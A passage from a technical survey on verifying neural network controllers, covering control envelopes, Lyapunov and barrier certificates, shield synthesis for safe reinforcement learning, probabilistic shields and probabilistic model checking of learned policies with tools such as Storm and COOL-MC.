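The tools found violations at 25.5 and 28.5, but the networks are not at fault. According to the benchmark's equations, even the strongest pull-up allowed, a third of the acceleration of gravity, can't keep the aircraft 100 feet above the intruder from every starting height. The aircraft are also at least 15 seconds from meeting when the ten seconds end, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

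### When a property of the network is enough

Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds, and the one for cruise control covers five. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that a car's safety shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. They return to open-loop verification, using a property derived from a proof about the whole system.

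The run-time rule for the braking car in the first section is to brake fully unless the distance d is greater than v²/16 plus a safety margin. If the controller updates every T seconds, a margin of vT is enough. Such a rule is called a control envelope, and the proof that it is safe doesn't involve a network. A verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the envelope in every state from which the car can still stop. The two-neuron network fails this test. With T = 0.1, a car 57 metres away at 30 metres per second must brake fully, but the network doesn't brake at all.

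Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the v² term. Teuber and colleagues enclose such terms between straight lines and use an SMT solver to discard the false counterexamples this creates. They applied the method to a larger version of the VerticalCAS networks, with an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. For intruders in level flight, they proved that the networks' climb and descent advice is safe for unlimited time after two of the eight previous advisories they examined, and found that it is unsafe after the other six. In one case the network's advice changes from a climb to a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures even after the two advisories that were safe with level intruders.

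### Certificates

An envelope requires someone to know already what safe control looks like. When nobody does, researchers can look for a certificate, which is a function of the state that proves a property for unlimited time. The two classic kinds are:

- A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For the car in its lane, V = x² works, because halving x always makes x² smaller.
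- A barrier function B shows that a system never becomes unsafe. It is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and no step leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive. For the same car, B = x² − 2 works. It is negative when the offset is below 1 metre, positive beyond 1.8 metres, and halving x never raises it.

If chance is involved, there may be no function that meets these conditions. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 in the starting states, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. V must also fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target or V exceeds 1/(1 − p). Then, with probability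 at least p, the system reaches the target without first becoming unsafe. This is because a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has at most a 1 in L chance of ever reaching L.

Suppose gusts of wind push the car sideways by a random amount each second, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The function V = x² equals 3.24 at the edge of the lane, 1.8 metres from the centre. The certificate guarantees a probability of at least 69% that the car gets within 0.6 metres of the centre before leaving the lane. The true probability is about 99%, so x² is a valid but weak certificate, and a better function would give a stronger guarantee.

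Finding a good function by hand is hard, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the procedure, which the tool Fossil automates. A learner trains the network on sampled states until it meets the certificate conditions at those states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If none exists, the network is a valid certificate. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because only the verifier's check counts as proof. The verifier can be an SMT solver or, as *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) notes, a tool such as α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

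If the learner never finds a certificate, the controller may still be safe. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that engineers often retrain a controller repeatedly without a clear idea of what to improve. It instead trains the controller and the certificate together, so that the controller becomes easier to certify.

Verification is harder than in open loop because it has to account for the certificate, the controller and the system's motion together. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) warn in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact checks are hard to scale to many state variables or deep networks. They instead use fast bound propagation and train the controller alongside a function showing that nearby trajectories move closer together. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) likewise uses interval bounds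 to certify continuous-time systems with random disturbances, including a pendulum with a neural controller.

### Controllers that use a camera

All these methods assume that the controller receives the state, such as a distance and a speed, but a controller with a camera receives pixels. Reachability analysis then has to bound the network's output over every image the camera could produce at a given distance. Nobody can write down that set, because it depends on the weather, the light, the road surface and what the pedestrian is wearing. This is a bigger obstacle than the network's size, since verifiers can already handle image classifiers as large as VGGNet16.

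One approach is to train a generative network to produce the images. It takes the distance and a few numbers that control the scene's appearance, and outputs an image. Connecting it to the controller creates a larger network that maps the state to the action, which a verifier can analyse like any other network. The 2024 emergency braking study in the first section used this approach. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 that similarly uses a generative model to represent changes to an image.

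Engineers can compare only samples of the generated pictures with real ones, so the closed-loop guarantee still depends on a test set.

Another option is to assume a limit on the camera system's error and verify the rest of the car for every error within that limit. Even a modest error can cause a crash. At 20 metres per second, the braking car needs 25 metres to stop and normally stops in time. If the camera system overestimates distances by 20%, full braking starts only about 24 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it. Engineers can again test the assumed limit but not prove it.

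### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, blocking the action that leads to the unsafe state may not be enough, because by then a car, for instance, may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining can also correct earlier decisions, but it changes the whole policy and may introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues observe that repair methods published up to 2025 typically work on individual trajectories and don't use the verifier's results during the repair. Most also fine-tune the network, so they aren't guaranteed to finish.

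The ReachECO method (2026) starts from the failed reachability analysis. It takes the sets of states in which the controller's next action is unsafe and looks for other actions that keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one update and searches for a safe sequence one step longer. For the braking car, it would keep going back until the car was far enough away to stop. It then changes the controller's actions there and repeats the forward analysis from the earliest point that the change affects. Two repairs may require different actions in the same place, so it also has to find a set of compatible changes.

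Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe for the stated time. The procedure may also end with "unknown", for example if the enclosures are too loose to show that a safe action exists. They used the procedure to repair unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a car moving in two dimensions.

Unlike ordinary neural networks, these controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells, assign one action to each, and run as circuits of simple logic tables. ReachECO can therefore change the action in one cell without changing any other cell. In a ReLU network, the same weights affect the output in many states, so correcting the controller's behaviour in one state can change it in others.

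## How does a shield keep a learning agent safe?

An agent in training tries actions partly to find out what they do, and a bad action can do real damage. Its policy also keeps changing, so a proof about the current policy may not hold after the next update. A shield checks each action rather than the policy. The emergency braking rule in the first section is a hand-written example, and shield synthesis computes such rules automatically.

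### Where the idea came from

In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor disables any event that could lead a system into a forbidden state but doesn't choose among the remaining events. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes a shield as this kind of supervisor, with the learning agent as the lower-level controller.

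The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, runs a simple controller that engineers can verify alongside a complex one that nobody can. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. NASA's learning F-15 had a similar fallback. Engineers had to design both backup controllers themselves.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to compute the safeguard automatically. They worked on hardware, and learning played no part in their paper. Chip designers often use components whose source code they cannot see, or build designs too large for a model checker. The team proposed computing a small circuit from a few critical properties and attaching it to the design's output. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller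 may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

A shield that always showed red to everyone would satisfy these rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore also required minimum interference: the shield changes the output only when it must, and as little as possible. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or delay its actions, but a circuit has to respond at once. After a violation, their shield may deviate from the design for at most k steps. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield stops trying to minimise the deviation and only enforces the rules.

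Two groups brought such safeguards to reinforcement learning at the same conference in 2018. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the 2015 method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a method based on theorem proving. It starts with a proof that certain actions keep a physical model safe, written in the logic that Teuber and colleagues later used for control envelopes. The learner may choose freely among those actions while a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the two disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try other actions. Fulton and Platzer call this justified speculative control. It handles continuous motion directly, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' method needs a model with finitely many states. However, somebody has to find the proof, while a shield is computed automatically.

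### A safety game on five cells

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and cell 4 is a pit. At each step the agent goes "forward" or "back" by one cell, and then the wind may push it one cell towards the pit. A wall stops it from going back beyond cell 0. Cell 3 is icy, so "back" fails there, but the wind can still move the agent.

Shield synthesis treats this as a game between the agent and its environment, which here controls the wind. The agent wins if it never reaches an unsafe state, and the environment may make any move that the model allows. The program works backwards from the pit:

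1. Mark the unsafe states. Here that is cell 4.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads to a marked state. This adds cell 3, because "forward" leads into the pit, and after a failed "back" the wind can push the agent in.
3. Repeat with the larger set. From cell 2, "back" leads to cell 1, or with wind leaves the agent in cell 2. Neither is marked, so cell 2 stays out of the set, and so do cells 0 and 1.
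4. Stop when a round adds nothing. The set has then reached a fixpoint.

The unmarked cells, 0 to 2, are the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays in that region.

| Cell | "Forward" leads to | "Back" leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | both |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | "back" |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | "back" |

So the shield blocks "forward" from cell 1 onwards, even though one step from cell 1 can't reach the pit. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the agent move onto the ice. Every cell in the winning region has at least one allowed action, so the guarantee holds indefinitely and for any policy, including a random one. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

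A shield needs some memory to enforce rules that involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The program turns the rules into a six-state automaton that tracks how recently the valve has moved. It then combines the automaton with 100 water levels and adds two special states, producing a game of 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because up to six more could flow in before the valve may close again.

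Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than it has to. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far in which the action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Before or after the agent's choice

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent picks one. Several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works for a policy that is already trained and fixed, and as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the agent needs no information about the shield.

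When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program has to choose a reward for the action the agent proposed. If the agent proposes "forward" and the shield executes "back", the program can punish "forward" or give it the reward that "back" earned. If it gives the reward for "back", the agent may learn to propose unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them before they do harm. Even if the program punishes unsafe proposals, the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

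An agent can still learn with a shield because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. An algorithm that provably converges on such processes therefore also converges with a shield, to the best policy the shield allows. This argument requires the shield to follow a fixed rule. If the shield chooses at random among several safe replacement actions, the probabilities may depend on the state but must not change over time. If the shield has memory, like the one for the valve, the learner needs access to that memory.

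This result is of little help for deep reinforcement learning, where many algorithms have no convergence guarantee even without a shield. It does not cover shields that engineers tighten or relax during training, an option that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also discusses.

### Allowing a little risk

The absolute shield in the corridor can make a goal harder to reach. If the goal were in cell 2, the agent could get there only by going "forward" from cell 0 and having the wind carry it the rest of the way. In other environments no action is perfectly safe, so an absolute shield doesn't exist.

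A probabilistic shield treats the wind as random rather than hostile, with a probability of, say, 0.05 at each step. For each action, it computes the risk of disaster within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. It allows the action if this risk is below a threshold.

Take ten steps in all. If the agent goes "forward" from cell 1, it usually lands in cell 2 and can retreat without any risk. With probability 0.05 it lands on the ice, where all it can do is try "back" for the nine remaining steps and hope for no wind. The minimal risk is therefore

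0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁹) ≈ 0.018

A threshold of 0.03 permits the move, but a threshold of 0.01 forbids it. "Forward" from cell 2 has a minimal risk of about 0.40, so both thresholds forbid it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a relative rule instead. The shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if its risk is too many times higher. This helps when every option is dangerous, because the shield always leaves at least one action open. In the corridor it changes nothing. Going "back" from cell 1 has zero risk, so the shield blocks any action there with a positive risk, however large the allowed multiple is.

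### Permitted risks add up

The figure of 0.018 is correct only if the agent plays safe after its one risky move, but nothing forces it to. Suppose it starts in cell 1 and goes "forward" whenever the shield with threshold 0.03 allows it. It steps to cell 2, the shield makes it go back, and it steps forward again. Over ten steps, its chance of falling into the pit is about 0.05, which is above the threshold. If the agent runs for a hundred steps and the shield always looks ten steps ahead, the chance is about 0.85.

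*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem and still prefers the rule. Counting risks the agent has already taken would make a shield harder to compute and penalize the agent for dangers it escaped. Preferring the rule is reasonable for an engineer who wants fewer accidents, but its threshold should not be mistaken for a limit on the total probability of an accident.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can enforce such a limit without blocking acceptable policies. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides is always fatal. In any run the shield observes only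 one side. If it allows the fatal action on both sides, it permits the always-fatal policy, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Absolute shields don't have this problem, because a limit of zero forbids both fatal actions.

Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields with different compromises. One keeps a running total of the extra risk taken, on the assumption that the agent would have played safe on the branches that didn't occur. In the corridor, the first "forward" adds 0.018 to the total, which has a limit of 0.03. A second one two steps later would add about 0.014 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it. But in the coin example, this shield allows both fatal actions. A pessimistic version uses the worst case for the other branches instead. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in tests it permitted the same actions as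 an absolute shield.

Their best results come from building a shield up gradually. The shield at first allows only the safest actions. When the agent proposes another action, the program checks whether the worst policy possible with that action allowed would still respect the limit. If so, the shield permits the action from the next episode on. The outcome depends on the order of the proposals, because permitting one action early can use up allowed risk that a more useful action would have needed.

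The team tested this on four small models, including a simulated drone that delivers packages. For a drone agent that ignores safety, with the total risk limited to 0.2, the results were:

| Shield | Risk of reaching a bad state | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Standard probabilistic shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Absolute shield | 0 | 21% |
| Built up during operation | 0.160 | 54% |
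| Built up beforehand from recorded runs | 0.200 | 66% |

The standard shield, a variant that limits the added risk of each action, had no effect here. In a power management model, it allowed an agent with a failure probability of 0.479, although the limit was 0.01. The new shields need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes, and run more slowly, but still handled at least 700 decisions per second.

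### Results in grid worlds and games

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without a shield in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and a small version of Pac-Man. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds. The simulated car had eight distance sensors and used a deep network to learn to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. In the water tank, the agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded one found it much sooner.

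The way the shield interacts with the learner also affects how well the agent performs. In a grid with a moving obstacle, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions, so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and was not punished for unsafe proposals. The other shielded versions stayed safe but learned worse routes.

These comparisons favour the shield in one respect, because in the grid worlds the researchers gave it an exact model, while the unshielded agent had to learn the same facts by crashing. The experiments show how much such a model helps when one is available.

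Jansen and colleagues tried larger versions of Pac-Man, in which the ghosts move at random according to behaviour learned from observation. A full model of one maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot that Pac-Man can eat doubles the number. But the dots have no bearing on whether a ghost catches him. Without them, about 10¹² states remain, and the program checked these in pieces of about a million, looking ten steps ahead. Averages over 300 training episodes were:

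| Maze | Ghosts | Score without → with shield | Games won without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. The shield for the largest maze also took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core. In a second experiment, forklifts had to avoid each other in a warehouse. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, so a shield may not need to cover every state.

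A strict shield can also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that must reach a target past some buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind displaces it. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it had to fly around the buildings, and its final reward was lower. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit from thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 near a slippery cliff. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded one reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

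All these agents know exactly where they are. If an agent can't tell cell 0 from cell 1, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in both, so it must block "forward" even in cell 0. In general, computing good policies under such uncertainty is very hard or even undecidable. Steven Carr and colleagues nevertheless built shields for partially observable environments in 2023 by allowing only some of the safe actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this keeps the guarantee in non-trivial examples and can speed up learning, particularly when rewards are rare.

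### Forty-two rules for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) tested six agents that other researchers had trained for high scores with four well-known algorithms. The tests used 42 safety properties written for 31 games. Some properties were hard to satisfy, such as never losing a life, and some needed almost no foresight, such as not stepping out of bounds.

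An Atari game has no equations that a verifier could use, because its rules are embedded in the game's code, so the team ran the games instead. They started each game from 30 slightly different positions, according to a longer version of the paper. After the start, both the game and the agent are deterministic, so running all 30 covers every case in this setting.

All six agents violated 24 of the 42 properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and random play satisfies those more than half the time. Some agents avoided dying, but agents also broke rules that look trivial. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, which the player can prevent by not firing.

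The team's shield copies the current state of the game, tries out possible moves a few steps ahead, and forbids any action that leads to a violation. With a five-step look-ahead, the shield made the agents satisfy all the properties that need little foresight and a few harder ones, without retraining them.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. With 18 possible actions, five steps already give up to 1.9 million sequences, though the shield rarely has to try them all. In Bowling, the mistake that makes a throw miss every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss, much further ahead than the shield can look. The longer version of the paper covers 43 properties, and one of the two agents it examines in detail violated 26 of them in every run, both with and without the shield. Shielded agents scored only slightly higher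 on average, which Giacobbe and colleagues take as a reason why training for a high score had not removed the violations.

### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee holds only within the model, which may differ from the real world. If the wind in the corridor blows with probability 0.10 instead of 0.05, the minimal risk of "forward" from cell 1 is about 0.061, more than three times the computed figure. If a gust can carry the agent two cells, even the absolute shield fails, because "forward" from cell 0 may end on the ice. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won, because no strategy can prepare for such a move. They argue that some model is necessary, because without one there is no way to know which actions are dangerous.

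One reply is that the model can be small. Jansen and colleagues had to describe how the ghosts move but could leave out the dots and the scoring, and the water tank model omits energy use. Engineers can check a short list of assumptions more easily than a full simulator. A shield may also use a cautious model that includes more behavior than can really occur, though it will then block more actions. This makes errors less likely, but it would not fix an omission like the two-cell gust.

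Another reply is to learn the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields from models in which each probability is known only to lie within a range. If the data put the probability of wind in the corridor between 0.02 and 0.10, a cautious shield would use 0.10 and block "forward" from cell 1 at a threshold of 0.03. As the range narrows, the shield can block fewer actions. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a neural network to predict how the game will continue and uses those predictions to look ahead. The guarantee is then statistical at best. The approach is also circular, because a reliable shield requires data, and an agent that starts with no knowledge has to gather its first data without one.

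Online shields calculate during operation, and only for the states that the agent may soon reach. This helps with models that are too large to process in advance, but it does not make them more accurate. The Atari shield avoided the problem of an inaccurate model only because it could run a copy of the game itself to test what would happen next, which is impossible with a real street.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with a backup controller, much as Simplex does. The shield allows an action only if the backup could still bring the system to a region known to be safe. On the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot never fell and collected the full bonus for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it. The paper concludes that a better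 backup controller, able to recover from more situations, may be essential for such systems.

### Robots and cars

Researchers first tried shields in small games and grid worlds, and most of the evidence still comes from there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes recent applications in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. Its examples, from 2021 and 2022, include a flexible robot arm and a planner for machines that move among people. The 2026 experiments described above all took place in simulation, and the largest model Heck and colleagues used has 87,000 states.

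Robots and cars move continuously, so a shield must either divide their states into finitely many cells or use other mathematics. Some shields use zonotopes, which also appear in reachability analysis. Control engineers have a closely related tool called a safety filter. Shielding several agents at once is harder still, since most verification questions become undecidable when each agent acts on its own information.

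The camera problem from the previous section also affects a shield for a car. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the shield checks the planned action as if the road were empty and allows it.

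## How do model checkers and planning researchers analyse a learned policy?

A probabilistic shield relies on calculating how likely a bad outcome is in a given Markov decision process. Model checkers did this calculation long before deep learning, and researchers can also apply it to a trained policy as a whole.

The shared use of MDPs made this an easy field to enter, and the equations are also much the same. A learning program estimates from experience how good each state is, while a model checker calculates this from known transition probabilities. Some researchers work in both areas. David Parker, who helped develop the model checker PRISM, also works on neural controllers. Sebastian Junges has worked on the model checker Storm, on probabilistic shields, and on a tool that connects Storm to reinforcement learning.

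### From a policy to a probability

An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so it has no single crash probability. A policy settles that choice in every state and so reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next.

Suppose a delivery robot follows a learned policy. At each step it crashes with probability 0.01, finishes its job with probability 0.05, and otherwise ends up in the same situation as before. Let x be the probability that it ever crashes. Then

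x = 0.01 + 0.94x

so 0.06x = 0.01, and x is about 0.167. The robot crashes on one job in six, although each step is 99% safe. A realistic chain has one such equation for every state, and the model checker solves them all together.

The time limit in the property makes a large difference. The probability that the robot crashes within ten steps is (1 − 0.94¹⁰)/6, or about 0.077, which is less than half the probability that it ever crashes.

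Suppose the robot also has a slower gait, with a 0.002 probability of crashing and a 0.02 probability of finishing at each step. If it always uses this gait, x is 0.002/0.022, or about 0.091. A model checker can also analyse the MDP without fixing a policy. Here it would find that every policy, including those that switch gaits at random, has a crash probability between 0.091 and 0.167. If 0.167 were acceptable, nobody would need to examine the network. Otherwise, the analysis has to include the policy that the robot learned.

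### PRISM and Storm

PRISM, which Parker developed with Marta Kwiatkowska and Gethin Norman, has its own modelling language. The user writes rules, each with a condition, an action and the probabilities of its possible effects. Properties are usually in a logic called PCTL. For example, the formula

P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal and has no collision before then. The U stands for "until". Storm, a newer tool, also reads PRISM models. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe its workflow as building the model, checking it, and extracting further information such as the best policy.

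One demonstration uses a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. This growth is the main obstacle for model checkers, because each new variable multiplies the number of states.

### An early test on a collision table

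Before neural controllers became common, model checkers already had a large policy to analyse in the score table of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied an early version that advises pilots to climb or descend. Von Essen did the work as an intern at NASA's Ames Research Center.

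In their model, two aircraft are 40 seconds away from being at the same point on the map. A near mid-air collision occurs if their heights then differ by no more than 100 feet. Pilots may react slowly, so each second a pilot who has not yet followed an ordinary advisory does so with a probability of 1/6. The height difference and the two climb rates each take 21 values, and there are 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response. Over 40 seconds, this makes 4,815,720 states.

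PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model, but the researchers gave up after it had spent ten minutes preparing the model for analysis. They wrote their own program instead. The time remaining can only decrease, so the values for each second depend only on those for the following second, and the program can discard all the others. This reduced memory use to 2.5% of what it would otherwise have been.

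From the worst starting state, the probability of a near-collision was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always obeyed at once, the worst-case probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, so almost all the risk came from slow reactions. The program also produced the most likely remaining failure, in which the intruder starts to climb faster and then eases off at the wrong moment. In some states the system gives no advice even though a near-collision is likely, but the chance of reaching such a state is at most 0.3%.

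These numbers are exact only for the grid of 21 values. The table's near-collision probability, averaged over a set of dangerous starting positions, was 4.85 in 10,000 on a grid about twice as fine and 2.90 in 10,000 on a much finer one. The researchers also simulated the original continuous equations 38.8 million times and estimated the probability at between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The coarser grids therefore overstated the risk, which is the safer kind of error, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou caution that they are not guaranteed to do so.

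They also recomputed the table itself on finer grids, keeping the designers' penalties for alerts and collisions. The new tables scored better on the combined objective but had more near-collisions than the old one, because they issued fewer alerts. The designers had chosen the penalties to balance alerts against collisions on the original grid, and the same penalties produced a different balance on the finer grids.

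*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) represents ACAS X and the flight of the aircraft as a Markov chain. It computes the probability of a given event and the most likely sequence of states leading to it.

### Running the network in every state it can reach

A model checker can build the Markov chain for a neural policy, which has no table to load, by running the network in each state to get its action. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built a tool, *COOL-MC*, that does this. It begins at the starting state, runs the network to get an action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the chain to Storm. Because the tool uses only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture.

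The results below come from a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Atari game James Bond, 15 steps | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 min | under 1 s |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | 4 min |
| The same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min | 5 min |
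| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | failed |

The tool verified that the trained taxi never runs out of fuel and always completes two jobs, and it had to visit only 3% of the states to do so. On the 10 × 10 grid, the policy can reach almost every state, so fixing the policy removes few states. However, it removes three quarters of the transitions, reducing them from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the Markov chain produced by fixing the policy.

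COOL-MC can also analyse a policy with a less precise sensor than the one used in training. Suppose the taxi's gauge can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool then allows any action the policy would take at any of these levels. This leaves some choices open, so the result is an MDP again, and Storm computes the best and worst cases. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) deals with policies that choose their actions at random. For these policies, the chain has to include every action that the policy takes with positive probability.

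Recent applications look more practical, though the models remain simplified. Gross (2026), in a second paper called *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. Over 20 years, the policy violated the safety requirement with probability 3.5%, while the best possible policy would never violate it. The trained policy also depended far more on the condition of one bridge than on the other two. Gross made up the deterioration rates, so the 3.5% figure does not apply to real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) analyses treatment policies in a hospital model small enough for Storm or PRISM to check in full without first fixing a policy.

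In November 2026, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used the same tool to check small, untrained networks whose weights two language models had written as plain numbers. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs, and until it had done so, its fuel could not be below 4 units while it carried a passenger. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but satisfied this requirement with probability 0. A language model then received the result from Storm and edited the weights, which raised the probability to 1.

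Two taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes lay in states that did not affect the result. State-by-state accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a policy achieves. Gross also took six networks that language models had written for two jobs and checked whether they could complete three. All six were perfect on the two-job task, but with three jobs, four always succeeded and two never did. The largest model checked in this test had 16,496 states.

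### When there are infinitely many states

COOL-MC can't list the states of a pole balancing on a cart or try every starting position, because position, speed and angle vary continuously. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) group the states into boxes and follow the boxes forward for a fixed number of steps, as in reachability analysis. If the network might pick different actions in different parts of a box, the program splits the box. Any box that contains an unsafe state counts as a failure.

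The randomness in their experiments comes from a fault that makes the controller execute an action twice with probability 0.2. The boxes and these probabilities form a finite MDP. Choices in an MDP usually represent a controller's decisions, but here they represent the researchers' uncertainty about where in a box the real state lies. Taking the worst choice every time therefore gives an upper bound on the true failure probability.

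Bacci and Parker managed to analyse seven steps of each of two small control problems. For a pendulum, the MDP had about 160,000 states at first, and 225,000 after they split the boxes further to improve the bounds. The run took about 50 minutes. The cart and pole needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to networks that output a probability for each action. These probabilities vary within a box, so the transitions carry ranges such as 0.2 to 0.3 instead of single numbers. To save time, the program can reuse an earlier set of states if it contains the new one, at some cost in precision. These are five of their results:

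| Task | Steps | Shape of the sets | Reuse | Failure probability at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | rectangles | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | octagons, split more finely | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

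The two rows for the ball concern the same policy. It never fails within 20 steps, so the entire 0.63 comes from the imprecision of the rectangles. The step counts are typically the largest the program could handle within three hours. For cruise control, that is seven decisions. The risk over a whole job can be far greater than over its first few steps, as it was for the delivery robot.

### Training a policy to satisfy a formula

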